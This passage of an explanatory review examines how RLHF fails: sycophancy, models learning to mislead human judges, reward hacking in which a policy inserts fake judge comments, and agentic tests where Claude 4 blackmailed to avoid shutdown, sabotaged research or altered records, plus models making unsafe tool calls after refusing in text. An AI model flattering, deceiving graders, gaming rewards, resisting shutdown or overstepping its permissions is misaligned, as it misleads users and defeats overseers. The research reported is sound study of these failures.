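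Changes that each look harmless can together reverse which answer the reward favours. Suppose the original reward scores a flattering answer one point below an honest one, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points in favour of flattery. The honest answer still leads by 0.6 points after any one change and by 0.2 after any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and training starts to favour flattery.

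Several checks could have caught the problem. The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to decide on its release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the evaluation and trial results and decided to release the model.

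The user trial could not have provided an independent check. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it shared the bias of the signal OpenAI had just added to training.

By Sunday, OpenAI had responded to early use by changing the model's standing instructions, which reduced some of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

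The episode supports both sides of the wider argument. Because users' approval rose as the quality of the advice fell, the failure reached a product that 500 million people used each week. But the fault was obvious, and the company found and reversed it within days. A subtler bias, or one that caused errors users cannot detect, might have remained.

### How people respond to flattering advice

Controlled experiments can measure that approval more precisely. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., Science, 2026) first compared advice from 11 models with advice from people, then tested how sycophantic advice affected 2,405 participants.

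Their headline result is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The figure is in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people approved of the user's action in 39% of the answers that took a clear position, and the models did so in about 87%. That is a gap of 48 points, and it means that the models approved more than twice as often. The 49 appears to be an average of this gap and two other results:

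- Models sided with the writer in 51% of posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The team had selected posts on which the community's verdict went against the writer, so the human figure was zero by design.
- Models approved in 47% of cases when users described actions such as lying or forging a signature. This set had no human answers for comparison.

The models' rates also leave out most of their answers. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list the counts for each model. Between 57% and 86% of a model's answers to general requests took no explicit position, and the team excluded these answers because human labellers could not classify them reliably. When all answers are counted, nine of the 11 models still gave explicit approval more often than people did, but the smaller Mistral model and Qwen did not.

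In two of the experiments, about 1,600 participants imagined themselves as someone whom Reddit users had judged to be wrong in a dispute. They then read a reply that either sided with them or did not. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The results below compare people who received sycophantic replies with those who received non-sycophantic ones.

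| Outcome | Imagined disputes | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the response | 9% to 15% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Telling them a reply came from an AI system made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

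The quality ratings matter most for RLHF, because a reward model would learn from ratings of this kind. People rated the advice more highly even though it made them less willing to repair a relationship. The preference was about as strong among participants who only imagined the dispute as among those who discussed their own. This is some evidence that raters don't need a personal stake to prefer such advice, although the participants who imagined the dispute had instructions to take the user's side of the story, much as Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

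The experiments probably overstate the appeal of flattery over good advice. Cheng and colleagues instructed the comparison model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", even in real conflicts they had chosen for their ambiguity. Some participants may just have disliked unfair criticism. The researchers included no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. All the participants lived in the United States. The researchers also trained no models, so their suggestion that optimising for satisfaction has already made models more sycophantic is an inference.

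### Whether sycophancy still rises with scale

Shapira's team write that sycophancy tends to rise with model size, but the evidence they cite begins with Perez's models from 2022. The rates in Cheng and colleagues' preprint allow a rough check on newer models. Each rate is the share of responses approving of the user's action, among those that took a clear position.

| Models compared | General advice | Harmful actions |
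|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | 91% and 91% | 59% and 57% |
| Mistral 7B and Mistral Small 24B | 77% and 90% | 24% and 40% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 91% and 91% | 67% and 57% |

The larger Mistral model was more sycophantic than the smaller one, but a ninefold increase in size made almost no difference for Llama. The models in each pair also differ in their training, so size may not explain the Mistral result.

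GPT-5 explicitly approved of harmful actions in 4% of all its answers, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. On general advice, its explicit approvals rose to 39%, from 19% for GPT-4o. A single sycophancy score would hide these opposite changes. The rise on general advice is also not necessarily sycophancy, since approving an ordinary plan may be sensible.

Developers have also reduced sycophancy deliberately. Anthropic, which measured the fault and trained against it, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions, a larger change than any in the table. Capability alone had not removed the problem by then. When Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev gave models false versions of competition mathematics problems in 2025, the best model still went along with the false claim 29% of the time.

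The covariance result suggests why the trend might differ by subject. A larger model has learned more facts, so its base policy should rarely endorse a false claim, and the same gap in reward then has less effect. Factual knowledge does not settle questions such as whether someone treated a friend badly. The base policy may be split almost evenly on these questions, which is where a small preference among raters has the most effect. A more capable model may also be better at predicting what the user hopes to hear.

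Sycophancy can also grow after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user immediately before a question, as an assistant with a memory might receive one, inappropriate agreement rose by seven percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different invented user also raised it, while a long analytical text slightly lowered it, so prompt length was not the cause. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Better raters might not prevent this, because raters usually compare answers without seeing months of a user's history.

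## Whether people can judge answers they could not produce themselves

Raters who know they tend to reward agreement can try to stop, but they can't penalise a mistake they don't notice. When raters could not do the work themselves, RLHF depends on their recognising a good answer. Leike expects that with AI help they can do this for long enough, but Cotra doubts it.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

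*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test with human judges. The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models and had people judge their answers from before and after RLHF. One model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs. The team knew which answers were right because readers with no time limit had settled the reading questions, and the programming problems had an average of 34 unit tests each.

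For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters. In a pilot, raters had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

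The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per answer and could run the program on their own tests. The table shows how often the judges accepted wrong answers and how much their approval of all answers rose.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in overall approval |
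|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Judges accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on the programming task, while the models' real accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, judges misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance.

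Lack of effort does not explain this, because the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. After training, the reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so judges relied on their own tests. One wrong program passed all four of a judge's tests but only 27% of the full set.

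Wen's team also trained models using true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and judges' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### What the model and its grader could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the ICLR 2026 blog track, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the code behind the reading experiment. During training, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. In 86% to 88% of cases, GPT-4o judged that the shortened passage did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models scored each argument without the passage, using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself.

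The policy usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. It could still earn more reward by arguing for that letter more persuasively.

They then re-ran the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

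To isolate the effect of the missing text, they removed it again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passage accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, although it had fallen when they reproduced the original setup. That fall must therefore have depended partly on the older model or its prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the critics' claim that missing text was the entire cause.

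According to Chandna's team, the original authors replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators often cannot check everything. The first author added that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. The critics answer that those judges had other information to help them, and that the paper never mentions these restrictions. The second claim is not quite right about the reward model, because an appendix table lists its inputs and omits the passage, though a reader could easily miss this.

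The critique re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how judges would have treated the repaired model's remaining errors. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but Chandna and colleagues did not test that. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt whether this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

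The critique does not undermine the human judges' results. The judges had the full passage and still accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers. The experiment therefore shows that a policy trained against a grader that cannot check facts can become more persuasive to people who have time to check only some of them, much as the theorem on partial observation would suggest. It no longer shows that this happens when the policy can find the truth and the grader can recognise it, because in the repaired run the policy could apparently earn reward more easily by being right.

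In the reading task, people are also limited more by time than by ability. Most people take about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, and readers with no time limit could answer the questions.

### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

If evaluators make mistakes, a capable model might still work out what they meant. A team at OpenAI that included Leike tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), using a small model in place of the human rater. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the strong model on correct labels, to show the best result they could expect. They measured success by

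share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is an accuracy. If the weak teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 62% has recovered 10% of the gap.

On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. When predicting the preferences in the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, they usually recovered only about 10%, and almost never more than 20%, even when the teacher was not much weaker. This result matters most for RLHF because the student here is a reward model that has learned from flawed judgements.

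Burns and colleagues found ways to improve on simple training. One rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher. When the gap in ability between teacher and student was widest, this raised recovery on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. None of their methods came close to full recovery for reward models.

When the gap between student and teacher was wide, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell before the student had seen all the data once, because it began copying the teacher's errors. With unlimited data, a student trained this way would copy its teacher perfectly and recover none of that gap. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, which is encouraging. But Burns's team warn that human errors may be easier to copy, since a future model will have learned a lot about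 how people think. Their students had also seen plenty of human-level work in pretraining, which may have made their abilities unusually easy to bring out.

The team did not train any policy against these reward models, so the results don't show how easily one could exploit them. Most of the early experiments also did not test the students on unfamiliar data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) did so in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using teachers of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and students of 8 billion. They trained reward models on one collection of preferences about helpfulness or harmlessness, then tested them on other collections about the same quality.

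Students often did nearly as well as the ceiling on the collection they had trained on, but their lead over the teacher could shrink or disappear on the others. One student trained on harmlessness data beat its teacher by 1.5 percentage points on that data but by only 0.5 on another collection. Le and colleagues suspected that training had distorted useful features from pretraining, so they added a penalty for changing the model's internal representations from their original values. For one student-teacher pair, this raised the student's lead on unfamiliar data from 0.6 to 4.4 points. In another pair, the student still scored 2.6 points below its teacher.

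### Advice from a single model

Unlike a small model standing in for them, people can cross-examine the system or look up its claims. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an OpenAI chat model that they knew was right most of the time. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

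Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all its answers. A rater who accepts everything is still useless for RLHF, because wrong answers then earn as much reward as right ones. Training depends on raters catching the model's errors, and their overall accuracy doesn't always show whether they do.

Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They moved less towards the model's own answer and did better on the questions it had got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance, but their stated probabilities were less accurate.

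In a second study, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and researched them online. Their confidence in the answers rose, even when the answers were wrong. Half of them also received guidance from the model on how to check its claims, but this gave no overall advantage. More checking helps little if people mostly find or notice evidence that supports the answer they have just read.

Recchia and colleagues also re-analysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a chat model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. Recchia's team think many of them answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works only while people know things the model does not, which is becoming less common.

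Assistance works better when the task consists of checks that people can carry out. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), 204 participants reviewed requests for court rulings against people who had not responded to a lawsuit. An AI assistant that helped them check each request against the legal requirements made them faster and more accurate. They sometimes relied on it too much, but they still caught most of its mistakes, and their accuracy improved by more than the assistant would have achieved alone. Checking requests against a list of requirements is very different from judging an original research plan.

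### Arguments on both sides

A single adviser can mislead a judge because no one is there to contradict it. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with a single adviser on claims about COVID-19 and found that judges were 10% more accurate with debate. The gain was 15.2% for judges who began with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for sceptics, who most needed correcting.

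Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tried debate with a much stronger model in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. The team arranged for about half the judges in each group to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
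|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Debate, with judges' votes weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

The gains from debate and from weighted voting were both statistically significant. But 58% is still a weak training signal, since guessing would give 50%. Part of the gain also came from bringing badly mistaken judges up to chance accuracy. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards produced no further gain.

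Judges were more accurate when they were confident, though. Across the debate and discussion groups, they were right 61% of the time overall after the debate, and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A developer could train only on those confident judgments, but would have to discard almost three-quarters of the data. The remaining questions would probably be the easier ones, leaving the hardest without supervision.

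### Critics for AI judges

Most recent experiments use a weaker model as the judge, as developers might if each generation of models supervised the next.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, a second model (the critic) examined the solution, and a weaker model (the judge) decided whether it was correct. In three of five pairings, the critic helped the judge significantly, mainly by reducing the rate at which it approved wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. The judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. For RLHF, reducing wrong approvals is more useful than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat it.

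A critic made Gemini 3 Flash much better at judging Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions to logic puzzles, even though Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles on its own and Pro solved 62.5%. This supports Leike's claim that judging answers is easier than producing them, at least for puzzles with a definite answer.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked less of the work itself when a critic was present, and tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. Because there were only five pairings, these conditions are a plausible explanation more than an established rule. In most cases the first critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

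### What happens as the gap widens

A stronger model writes answers that are harder to find fault with, but it can also be better at criticizing answers. Whether people can still judge its answers depends on which improvement is larger and on how well they can use the criticism.

Recchia's team cite experiments by Khan and colleagues in which judges who heard from a single adviser agreed with it more often when it was stronger. Half of the advisers had to defend a wrong answer, so judges were less accurate with stronger advisers. Debate seems to work better. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) found on most of their question sets that a judge became more accurate as its own general ability grew, while the debaters' ability made little difference.

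That did not make debate reliable across large gaps in capability. Engels's team estimated how often a weaker system would succeed in overseeing one rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, a gap at which the stronger player would normally win about 91% of contests. The estimate was 51.7% with debate, using intermediate models where they helped, and it was lower for stronger systems. These figures come from curves fitted to results from AI judges, so they are at best a rough guide to how well people would do.

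Very weak judges may struggle to follow an argument between experts. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest AI judge by 6.3% on average but made two stronger judges worse, by 3.7% and 2.8%. The stronger judges apparently learned something from the conflict that the weakest one missed.

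Carro and colleagues also tested their debates on AI judges, and the results varied widely. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3, with only 4 billion parameters, fell from 72% to 47%, no better than guessing. Panels of AI judges did not solve the problem. When all the members were copies of one model, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. In panels of different models, they gave up wrong answers more often.

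### When training turns the help into a weapon

The advisers in these tests were already trained and did not learn from the judge's verdicts. In RLHF they would, and a policy might learn to exploit the judge through the arguments that are supposed to help it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge that was not given the correct answers.

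When the judge saw only the solutions, the policy soon learned to fool it. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained text that imitated comments from the judge or a critic. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The team then had the same model also act as a critic, and rewarded the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when a program checked the answers.

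With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more than the two-point gain. On a task without known answers, developers could not tell when accuracy had started to fall, so they would need a method that preserves accuracy even if they train for too long.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited this judge sooner, even with a critic. Letting the solver answer the critic made up for much of the damage, and accuracy was then almost the same as with the normal judge and a critic but no reply from the solver. The extra argument therefore helped in training, although Elasky's team had found no benefit from it when the models were not learning.

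The critic could mislead the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The team believe debate training will usually end like this unless something restrains the players. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it, but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Even with a limit, the critic facing the weakened judge invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question.

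A further experiment suggests that the judge was the main obstacle. The team used the correct answers to train the critic in two ways. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

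## Whether behaviour trained in chat carries over to new situations

A better evaluator improves feedback only on the responses it evaluates. Models produce most of their responses after training, to prompts that evaluators never covered, so good behaviour depends on how far what a model learned in training carries over to new prompts. Safety training has covered far fewer languages and formats than pretraining, so a model may be able to do a task in a language or format that its safety training did not cover.

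Leike and Amodei expect pretraining to make up much of the difference. Early experiments gave this view some support, but less than their headline results suggest.

### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model: one with only supervised fine-tuning, one with RLHF as well, and one that used best-of-16 sampling. They tested models trained to summarise Reddit posts by having them summarise news articles. They tested models trained to follow instructions on prompts from other public collections and on requests that packed several dependent steps into one prompt. GPT-4 judged the results.

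RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on every test, with both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, but its performance sometimes fell just as much when the prompts changed. All three models lost about the same amount in the move from Reddit to news, and similar amounts on the public collections. RLHF held up much better only on the multi-step requests, which were the hardest shift. The paper describes the results as "mixed" after accounting for how well each model did on familiar prompts.

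RLHF also made the model's answers more alike. When it wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, the summaries of a given post varied much less in wording and meaning. Even its summaries of different posts resembled one another slightly more. A stronger KL penalty, which is supposed to preserve variety, lowered both variety and quality.

Later work suggests that the data can matter as much as the training method. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), supervised fine-tuning seemed to produce memorisation largely because every training prompt used the same wording. With varied prompts and worked reasoning, it matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, supervised fine-tuning carries over to new problems if they call for solution methods that were common enough in training.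 With K possible methods, a method's share of training must reach 1/log K, or about 14% when K is 1,000. Both studies concern solving tasks rather than how a model treats people.

### Reward models on unfamiliar inputs

If the reward model fails to carry over to new prompts, training on them will reinforce the wrong responses. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested how well a reward model carries over by translating English posts and their summaries into French, Spanish and German. On the English originals, the reward model picked the summary that people preferred 72.3% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 70.3% when only the posts were translated, to 65.7% when only the summaries were, and to 64.4% when both were.

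Guessing would score 50%, so translating the summaries removed about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing, and translating the posts removed 9%. Reward models therefore seem weaker on unfamiliar responses, which optimisation produces, than on unfamiliar prompts.

The reward model was also overconfident. When LeVine's team scrambled some of the words in the summaries, its accuracy at first fell faster than its confidence, which caught up only when the text was badly garbled. No policy would drift towards random words, and the team do not present the test as realistic. But if real drift works in a similar way, the reward model would become overconfident early, while the policy's responses still looked fairly normal.

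Kirk's larger reward model did better, scoring 75.8% accuracy on Reddit summaries and 71.6% on news. The team think this drop may not reflect a real loss of ability, because human raters also agree with one another less often about the news summaries. DPO's implicit rewards seem to carry over less well. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites an accuracy drop of up to 7% when these rewards are used to score another model's responses.

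Agentic tasks are a bigger change from chat, because the response is a whole record of actions. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a reward model trained to tell successful attempts from failed ones. Its score is roughly the chance that it ranks a success above a failure, so guessing gives 0.5. It scored about 0.86 for familiar agents. For an unfamiliar agent, its score rose from 0.795 after training on one other agent's attempts to 0.835 after training on two. On unfamiliar benchmarks, it did no better than an untrained version, however many agents it had learned from.

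General-purpose models have also struggled to judge agents' safety. In *Agent-RewardBench* (2025), GPT-4o judged 61.4% of agents' steps correctly overall, but only 39.2% of the steps that tested safety. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 57.9% and 22.4%. Both models are now old, but they date from when developers were starting to train agents seriously.

Coverage is also the main condition in theoretical work. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove that the error from learning on a limited sample shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so four times the data halves it. The proof assumes that the reward is linear and that the data already cover the relevant features.

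### Why Claude 4 misbehaved as an agent

The best-studied case of thin training coverage in a commercial model is Claude 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. In fictional test scenarios where it acted as an agent with access to a company's emails and tools, it sometimes took seriously harmful actions. In one scenario, the information available to the agent showed that it was about to be shut down and that the person responsible was having an affair, and it could attempt blackmail to prevent the shutdown. Other companies' models also misbehaved in similar tests.

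Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

- Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded this behaviour by accident.
- The behaviour might have spread from other parts of training, such as those meant to improve the model's abilities.
- The safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

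Anthropic concluded that Claude 4 misbehaved in agentic tasks largely because its safety training had not prepared it for them. The vast majority of that training used ordinary chat data with no tool use, which had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat. Similarly, when Anthropic applied chat-based RLHF to a model that had learned to reward hack, the model's behaviour improved in chat but not in agentic tasks.

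According to the reversion hypothesis, when a model faces a situation that safety training did not cover, it treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it like the stories in its pretraining data. Many of those stories are science fiction in which the AI behaves badly.

In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. This suggests that the safety training had become tied to a particular character. The model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the behaviour.

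In the other experiment, the team trained a base model on invented stories in which an AI acts well, then gave it the same general fine-tuning as a model that had not been trained on the stories. The stories did not describe blackmail or resemble the test scenarios, but the model trained on them misbehaved less. With a much larger collection of stories and documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

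The evidence against the other two explanations is less complete. Kutasov's team gave several versions of a smaller model further reinforcement learning, and their behaviour kept improving, even in a version that had not seen the stories or documents. If the safety rewards had been encouraging misbehaviour, behaviour should have worsened. But the run used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so it cannot rule out a contribution from reinforcement learning on coding or mathematics. Models blackmailed more than 60% of the time before any reinforcement learning of their own, which is some evidence against such a contribution. However, their fine-tuning data came from an earlier model's reinforcement-learning run and could have passed on some of that model's habits.

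### What it took to close the gap

The team first tried training on scenarios much like the test. They had Claude generate thousands in which an agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and an AI judge removed every response in which the agent chose the unethical option. Training Sonnet 4 on the remaining 10,000 or so responses reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

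They then changed the reasons in the responses while keeping the good behaviour. They generated responses with added instructions to think about ethics, honesty and human authority, then deleted those instructions before training. One response generated without the instructions turned down a chance to sabotage a rival AI after mostly weighing its assigned goals, while responses generated with them were more likely to explain why the action would be wrong. After training on these responses, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

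In the most efficient data, the user faced an ethical dilemma, rather than the AI, and the AI gave careful advice. For example, a user might describe having to decide whether to let automated defences on a power grid act with less human approval. The table compares the results.

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test | 30 million | 15% |
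| Near-copies with better reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| Near-copies with better reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice without the final rewrite | | 19% |

Claude drafted the advice, then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. The last row shows that the same kind of conversation barely helped without this rewrite, so the subject of the data was not enough on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think the rewritten advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning instead of correct answers. That fits the results, but the rewrite may also have improved the advice in other ways.

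These experiments mostly used supervised fine-tuning because it is quicker to repeat. According to the team, the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning when the rewards were well chosen.

That condition is a problem for RLHF, because the reward model had weaknesses too. The team also tried using their RLHF preference model to select responses to the near-copies, and it worked even worse than the AI judge. They think the preference model, like Claude, was poor at recognising good behaviour in these scenarios. Running RLHF on agentic prompts would probably not have closed the gap without a better reward model.

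Training on the ethical advice also carried over better. On a broader automated audit, the model trained on it behaved best overall, while training on near-copies of the test brought little improvement. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies, and it almost never blackmailed in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Training on near-copies had made the test a poor guide to Sonnet 4.5's general behaviour.

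The team also tried changing only the format of chat conversations containing harmful requests, by adding descriptions of tools and longer, more varied background instructions. The tools were of no use for the requests. When training included these conversations, behaviour in the agentic tests improved faster during reinforcement learning. *Teaching Claude Why* calls the effect substantial in its introduction but small, though significant, in its results section. Because the tools and the instructions changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

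More varied training data is not a reliable remedy. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested this on guard models, which watch other models' conversations for misconduct. Training on more diverse safety data consistently helped them detect some unfamiliar problems, such as scheming, but for others it made no difference or made detection worse.

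The strongest point for the optimists is that about three million tokens of advice on other people's dilemmas, a tiny amount by the standards of pretraining, changed how a model handled its own. This is what one would expect if training mostly selects from what a model already knows. But that selection needs good guidance, which here came from a written constitution and repeated rewriting, not from human comparisons. Developers also had to know that the gap existed. Leike's report that simple additions to the training data had almost eliminated harmful actions by agents appears to rest on this work, and his colleagues do not claim that the methods would prevent reward hacking.

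### Refusing in words and acting with tools

Researchers outside Anthropic have found the same kind of gap in other models. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matching requests with and without tools, in finance, healthcare, education and law. They checked whether each model made forbidden tool calls for the harmful requests it had refused in chat.

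| Model | Parameters (billions) | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 7 | 67% | 10% |
| Mistral | 7 | 44% | 29% |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 75% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 63% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 76% | 23% |

Qwen3 and Llama refused harmful requests about equally often in chat, but with tools, Qwen3 was more than twice as likely as Llama to go ahead. A low rate of tool calls is not always reassuring either, since Command R called a tool for only 11% of all harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe.

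The versions with tools were also worded differently because they requested specific tools by name, so the wording may explain some of the gap. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by using identical prompts. Violations still rose substantially when tools were available, even for prompts that the models refused in text.

Gupta's team also looked inside the models for a signal that accompanies refusal in chat. It was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present, and in all five a weaker signal made an unsafe call more likely. We would expect this if the models had learned to refuse mainly in text. But restoring the signal to its chat level prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four models, and mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all. The weaker signal therefore seems to explain only part of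 the problem.

Stronger models have the problem too. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six frontier models with adversarial prompts in *Mind the GAP*, and each sometimes refused in text while making the forbidden tool call. Safety instructions made this less common but did not eliminate it. Much of the difference between the models came from how often they used tools, not from how well they chose which tools to use. Anthropic retrained a model to find the cause, but none of these studies did.

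### New scenarios for newer models

The original blackmail scenario no longer reveals much about current models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested four newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on it and on a corporate espionage scenario, and found no harmful actions in 48 attempts. The paper suggests that developers now train their models to refuse these well-known scenarios. Even if every attempt had the same chance of harm, 48 would be too few to rule out a rate of about 6%.

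Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, therefore wrote new scenarios. Their team included researchers from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, so the work is only partly independent. In one scenario, an agent objects to an experiment it has to run. In another, a company founder wants help hiding a suspicious payment. The table shows how many of 20 runs went wrong.

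| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Hid the interference | Altered records to hide the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
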